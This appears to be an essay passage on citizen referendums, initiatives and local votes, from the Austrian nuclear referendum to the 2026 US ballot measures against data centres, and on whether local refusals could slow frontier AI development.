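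This outcome is unusually easy to credit to citizens, since the plant would have opened if about 15,000 of them had voted the other way. Their motives are less clear. Kreisky had hinted at resigning if the government lost, and some conservatives who had nothing against nuclear power probably voted no to get rid of him. (He stayed, and won a larger majority the next year.) But a binding vote takes effect whatever the voters' reasons. The vote had no force outside Austria, and in 2000 a Czech utility started a reactor at Temelín, near the border, despite Austrian protests.

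Sweden's March 1980 referendum on nuclear power was advisory, and all three options included an eventual end to nuclear power. Parliament then set a deadline of 2010 but let the industry finish its twelve reactors. Later parliaments dropped the deadline, and six of the twelve were still running in the mid-2020s.

Even a losing initiative can change the law. In June 1976, Californians voted about two to one against an initiative that would have severely restricted nuclear power. Days earlier, legislators trying to head it off had passed a milder law that banned new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. No utility has started building a nuclear plant in the state since, though few would have wanted to after the late 1970s.

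### Why similar movements got different results

Anti-nuclear campaigners in different countries had similar goals but very different success. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), Herbert Kitschelt argued that their results depended on how open each state was to new demands and how well it could carry out its own policies. A state is more open if, for example, its legislature is independent of the government. It is better at carrying out policy if power is centralised and courts rarely interfere.

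| Country | Openness | Ability to carry out policy | Opponents' main tactics | Result by the mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | High | High | Parties, lobbying, referendum | Changed national policy |
| United States | High | Low | Hearings, lawsuits, state ballots | Delays and higher costs |
| West Germany | Low | Low | Mass protests, site occupations, lawsuits | Delays and higher costs |
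| France | Low | High | Mass protests, site occupations | Little change |

American and West German opponents could not change national policy, but they found courts and regional authorities that could delay individual plants. French opponents found hardly any institutions with that power.

Four countries are too few to separate the effects of these features from those of other differences between them. France had little coal or oil of its own, and American utilities had economic reasons to stop ordering reactors. Later events also changed the ranking, as Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 while Sweden abandoned its phase-out. The theory is therefore better at explaining how opponents acted, and how soon they got results, than at predicting which results would last. The campaign against data centres does so far fit the American pattern of delaying one project after another.

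### A lay board in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. Biologists disagreed about how dangerous this was. New federal safety guidelines bound only researchers who received federal money. After two crowded hearings, the city council called a three-month pause on the riskier experiments, which it later extended, and the city manager appointed a board of residents to study the question.

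The members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a heating-oil dealer and a structural engineer, and none of them was an expert in the field. They questioned scientists from both sides for about four months. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research with stricter safeguards than the federal ones. The council turned most of their advice into law that February. It was the first American law on recombinant DNA. It covered private laboratories as well as federally funded ones, banned the most hazardous class of experiments and led to a permanent biosafety committee.

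The board resembled a citizens' assembly, except that an official had picked its members. It had more effect than most assemblies because the council it advised could stop the research. The residents changed how the research was done but delayed it by only months, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

Harvard could hardly leave Cambridge, which gave the city power over it. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but that city could not simply copy the Cambridge law, because California's SB 53 preempts new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

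### California's privacy initiative

In 2018 the property developer Alastair Mactaggart submitted about 629,000 signatures for a privacy initiative in California, above the roughly 366,000 required. The initiative would have let people find out what data companies held on them and stop companies from selling it. Mactaggart had spent about $3 million on the campaign.

State law lets sponsors withdraw an initiative until the state certifies it for the ballot, and the deadline that year was 28 June. Mactaggart offered to withdraw his initiative if legislators passed an acceptable law by then. They wrote the California Consumer Privacy Act in about a week. Both chambers passed it unanimously on the last day, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it within hours.

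Technology companies disliked the bill but had two reasons to prefer it to the initiative. The initiative would have allowed people to sue over any violation, while the bill limited private suits to data breaches. Legislators could also amend the bill later by an ordinary majority. They cannot amend a law passed by voters unless that law allows it, and Mactaggart's initiative would have required a 70 per cent vote in each chamber.

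The threat of a vote best explains the statute. In 2017 legislators had let a narrower privacy bill stall after the industry lobbied against it, and a year later they reused its number for the compromise. The Cambridge Analytica scandal had made privacy more popular in the meantime, which helps explain why the companies feared a vote but not why the legislature finished on the day of the deadline.

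The companies then lobbied to weaken the act before it took effect. Mactaggart responded with a second initiative, Proposition 24, which won 56 per cent of the vote in November 2020. It created a state privacy agency and allows legislators to amend the law only in ways that further its purpose. The result has lasted, but it depended on a millionaire who decided what to ask for and negotiated the terms, while ordinary citizens signed the petitions and voted.

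### Proposition 22

Companies can also pay to gather the signatures that put an initiative on the ballot. In 2019 California passed a law that threatened to make many Uber and Lyft drivers employees. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, an initiative to keep drivers as independent contractors with some new benefits. Unions and other opponents spent about $20 million. The measure won with 59 per cent of the vote in November 2020, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. Most amendments require a seven-eighths majority in each chamber under the measure's text, which makes it very hard for legislators to reverse.

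Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999) found that business groups were much better at defeating initiatives than at passing them. Proposition 22 may have been an exception because the companies behind it could campaign through their own apps and offer drivers something in return.

### The 2026 proposals on children and AI

Child-safety campaigners tried a bargain like Mactaggart's with the AI industry. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill to keep unsafe companion chatbots away from minors. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed lobbying by technology companies. The group filed an initiative that month, and OpenAI filed a rival one in December. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI, children's advocates join forces on initiative to protect kids from chatbots* (2026),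 OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense wanted new bans on what AI systems children could use. Whichever initiative got more votes would have cancelled the other (Ballotpedia, 2025).

The two organisations merged their proposals on 9 January 2026, and Common Sense Media (2026) presented the joint measure as the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. Common Sense Media appears to have given up a good deal, based on official summaries from the California Secretary of State. Its own initiative would have banned companies from giving children any AI product with an "unacceptable risk" and authorised new financial penalties in lawsuits over actual harm. The joint version relied on age estimation, parental controls, annual audits and enforcement by the attorney general. Other campaigners said it would shield companies from accountability, according to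 LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

None of these proposals reached the ballot. By 12 February OpenAI had decided not to go ahead, according to a statement by two of its critics, Encode AI and Fairplay (2026). The state's records list Common Sense's original initiative as failed on 7 July and the joint one on 21 August.

Campaigners got a statute instead. On 10 September Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the law requires crisis support, age verification and parental controls. It also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful outputs, including those that encourage self-harm or emotional dependence. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic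 all negotiated over the text, and Anthropic won an exemption because it does not allow users under 18.

The initiatives probably helped by bringing OpenAI into negotiations, but the evidence is weaker than for the privacy law. Mactaggart already had the signatures when legislators passed the privacy law. OpenAI had dropped the chatbot measure seven months before Newsom signed the bill, and by then the families' lawsuits were a more obvious source of pressure. OpenAI had also moved from opposing state AI laws to shaping them, as Forlini describes. Deals to keep measures off the ballot have become routine in California. Democratic leaders were making them with several interest groups that June, according to CalMatters' *California leaders yet to reach deal* (2026).

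Two other proposals would have directly affected frontier AI development. Alexander Oldham, who lives near San Francisco and had never worked on a campaign, proposed a state AI safety commission. Companies would have had to notify the commission before expanding their systems' capabilities, and it could have limited the expansion if a company's safety plan was inadequate, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). Poornima Ramarao, the mother of a former OpenAI employee who died in 2024, proposed a board to oversee research non-profits that had converted into businesses or moved assets to them, a description that fits OpenAI. Such companies would have needed the board's approval before materially expanding an advanced AI system's capabilities.

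Oldham dropped his proposals after it emerged that he was the stepbrother of a senior Anthropic employee. He said that OpenAI had pressured him and that he had written the proposals himself with legal help from chatbots, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). Ramarao's initiative failed in August for lack of signatures. Each measure would have needed 546,651 signatures within 180 days. Collecting them would cost about $5.5 million at an assumed $10 per signature, before any advertising. Any California voter may propose an initiative on frontier AI, but few could afford to collect the signatures.

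### City bans on facial recognition

Persuading a city council costs much less than passing a ballot measure. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition, and more than a dozen other cities followed. Civil liberties groups had drafted model rules and organised residents to support them.

Several of these restrictions did not last. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 and let the police use it again for violent crimes in 2022, after an increase in murders. Virginia's legislature stopped local police from using it without state approval in 2021 and relaxed the rule a year later. In 2024 San Francisco's voters approved a measure that loosened the city's controls on police surveillance more generally. That same year, The Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring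 forces to run searches that their own cities prohibited.

The bans were binding, but each applied only within its own city, and any later council could change it by an ordinary vote once public opinion shifted. Residents can make a ban harder to reverse by writing it into the city's charter, its local constitution, which usually takes another popular vote to amend. Several campaigns against data centres have done this.

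### The data-centre votes of November 2026

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, and supporters of restrictions won 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ohio held 21 of the votes and Illinois seven. Many of the details below come from *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

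- Bans: Sunbury and three other Ohio cities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Piqua and four other Ohio communities banned them outright, and Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its charter.
- Conditions: a community in Wisconsin will require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million.
- Rejected proposals: voters in Nevada refused to allow data centres in an area south-east of Las Vegas.
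- Advisory questions: voters in New Jersey and parts of Illinois declined to endorse new data centres.

Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. Its voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centres.

The 25-megawatt limits would rule out sites anywhere near the size frontier developers now want. Stargate Frontier, a site under construction in Texas, is planned to have 1,820 megawatts, about 73 times the limit.

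The score of 40 to 1 combines binding bans with advisory votes, which makes the result look clearer than it was. Counts also differ. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) refers to thirteen states, and Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes only questions directly about data centres.

Opponents could also force votes in towns where they were already strong. Citizens rather than officials initiated more than half the measures, and 77 per cent of voters voted for restrictions, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). But national polls suggest that the choice of towns explains little of this result. In an NBC exit poll, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026)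 cites a University of Massachusetts poll from earlier in the year, in which only 11 per cent of Americans said they would support an AI data centre locally.

Most of the reasons voters gave were local: electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control to this list. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. The campaigns also crossed party lines. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, helped ten cities and villages draft charter amendments, and all ten passed.

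In Piqua, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. Other councillors have probably noticed, and some may refuse a developer without waiting for a petition.

### Data centres in the candidate races

Data centres were also an issue in elections for higher office. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for a moratorium on data centres until the state passes laws on their water and electricity use and their effects on air quality and property rights. Six weeks before the election, Abbott had ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres, as Stanciuc reports. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for a pause. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after making data centres a central issue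 in his campaign.

Ruddock reports that Georgia's voters also gave Democrats control of the Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996. The commission regulates what the state's main electricity company charges and which power plants it builds. Few elected bodies have more influence over whether a large data centre gets electricity and who pays for it.

The issue's effect on the outcome of these races is uncertain. In the NBC poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were at least a major influence on their vote for Congress, according to Whalen. But voters can name several major factors, and Ruddock, who welcomes the results, points out that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race. The cost of living and anger at the Trump administration also favoured the Democrats. The Daily Yonder, a rural news site, found that local data centres had a mixed effect on how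 rural counties voted. Abbott's halt to permits is perhaps better evidence of influence than the defeat, since it shows that a governor who had welcomed data centres saw them as a liability.

Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions to help the industry's allies in races around the country, with little success, according to Ruddock.

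### How much construction opponents have stopped

The votes came after a year of refusals. Opposition groups had doubled in number to 833 across 49 states by the spring, according to *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026). Estimates of what they have achieved vary with the definition:

- Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March.
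- For April to June, the same research group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).
- The research firm Relae counts only projects that stopped. It found 16 between July and September, worth $64 billion, compared with seven a year earlier. Local governments denied permission to seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five, as *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports.
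- Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) uses public records and financial information to estimate cancellations linked to local opposition up to early October.

The three quarterly figures add up to $262 billion, which agrees with Heatmap's total only by coincidence, because the first two include projects that may still go ahead. All of these values are also based on developers' announced plans. Developers often pursue several sites for one project and might have dropped some of them anyway.

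For comparison, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) mentions a forecast of $32 trillion in data-centre investment by 2050. Heatmap's figure is less than 1 per cent of that, but it covers nine months, while the forecast covers about 24 years. Spread evenly, the forecast comes to about $1.3 trillion a year, and cancellations at the 2026 rate would be roughly a quarter of that annual amount. The true share is probably lower, because investors can spend the money elsewhere after a refusal. Investment was still rising in September.

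Opponents may do more damage to plans for later years. Goldman Sachs estimated after the elections that about 45 per cent of planned American data-centre capacity is in states likely to restrict data centres, according to Stanciuc. Most projects due in 2027 are already under way, and those planned for 2028 and after face more regulatory risk, according to EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026).

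### Can local refusals slow frontier AI?

A refused project may move to another county, state or country, but moving becomes harder as more places refuse. According to Data Center Watch, state legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and Maine's House came within one vote of imposing the first statewide ban. By September New York's governor had launched a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, one of several restrictions listed in the group's *Briefing 09/24/2026*. After the elections, leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium, which would close the whole country to new sites, though President Trump would almost certainly veto it.

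Higher levels of government can also overrule local ones. States generally control how much power their cities have over land, and Congress has limited local zoning before. Since 1996, federal law has barred towns from refusing a mobile-phone mast because residents fear its radio emissions, if those emissions meet federal standards. Uko reports that President Trump has said communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", so his administration would presumably support similar federal limits on local power to block data centres.

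Voters' focus on local costs might protect their bans on data centres from a federal challenge. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's restriction on new nuclear reactors because the state had justified it on economic grounds, whereas federal law reserved nuclear safety to the federal government. Trump's December 2025 executive order targets state AI laws, not rules about water and land. A town that refuses a data centre over its electricity bills therefore has a stronger legal case than one that refuses it to prevent a catastrophe.

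The same focus makes the opposition easier for companies to buy off. A developer can build its own power supply, recycle its cooling water and pay the town a generous sum. People who oppose a project because of their bills may then accept it, though private power can cause a new dispute, as xAI's turbines did near Memphis. Such concessions would leave people who fear the AI itself with fewer allies.

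Local votes and permit decisions could have a real effect on frontier AI because suitable sites are scarce. A large AI campus needs hundreds or thousands of megawatts, a grid connection and a great deal of land, and few places can offer all three soon. Nexus Hubbard, a Texas site that will mostly serve Anthropic, is to have 6,400 megawatts, which no developer could replace quickly.

Suppose developers planned to add 50 gigawatts at a steady rate over a year. If refusals removed a tenth of this and nothing replaced it, developers would reach 50 gigawatts about 40 days late. If refusals removed the full 45 per cent in the states that Goldman Sachs identified, the delay would be about ten months. That is a long time in this field, but it is an upper limit, since many restrictions will be milder than a ban and some projects will move.

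Companies also decide how to use the capacity they have, so a developer short of computing power could raise prices or limit customers' use to keep its largest training runs on schedule. The shortage would then slow the spread of AI more than the development of new models. It also wouldn't make those models safer, because a zoning board examines noise and water use and doesn't review the models' test results.

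A council cannot easily make safety a condition of a permit. The Supreme Court requires the conditions on a land-use permit to relate to the project's local effects, so a court would probably reject a rule about how the owner trains its models. A state has more freedom to attach conditions to its tax breaks. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion according to research that Ruddock cites. Its incoming senator, James Talarico, wants to end the exemption, but the legislature could instead keep it only for developers that accept independent safety tests. Federal law might still preempt such a condition, but developers would have a financial reason to accept the tests even where no law requires them.
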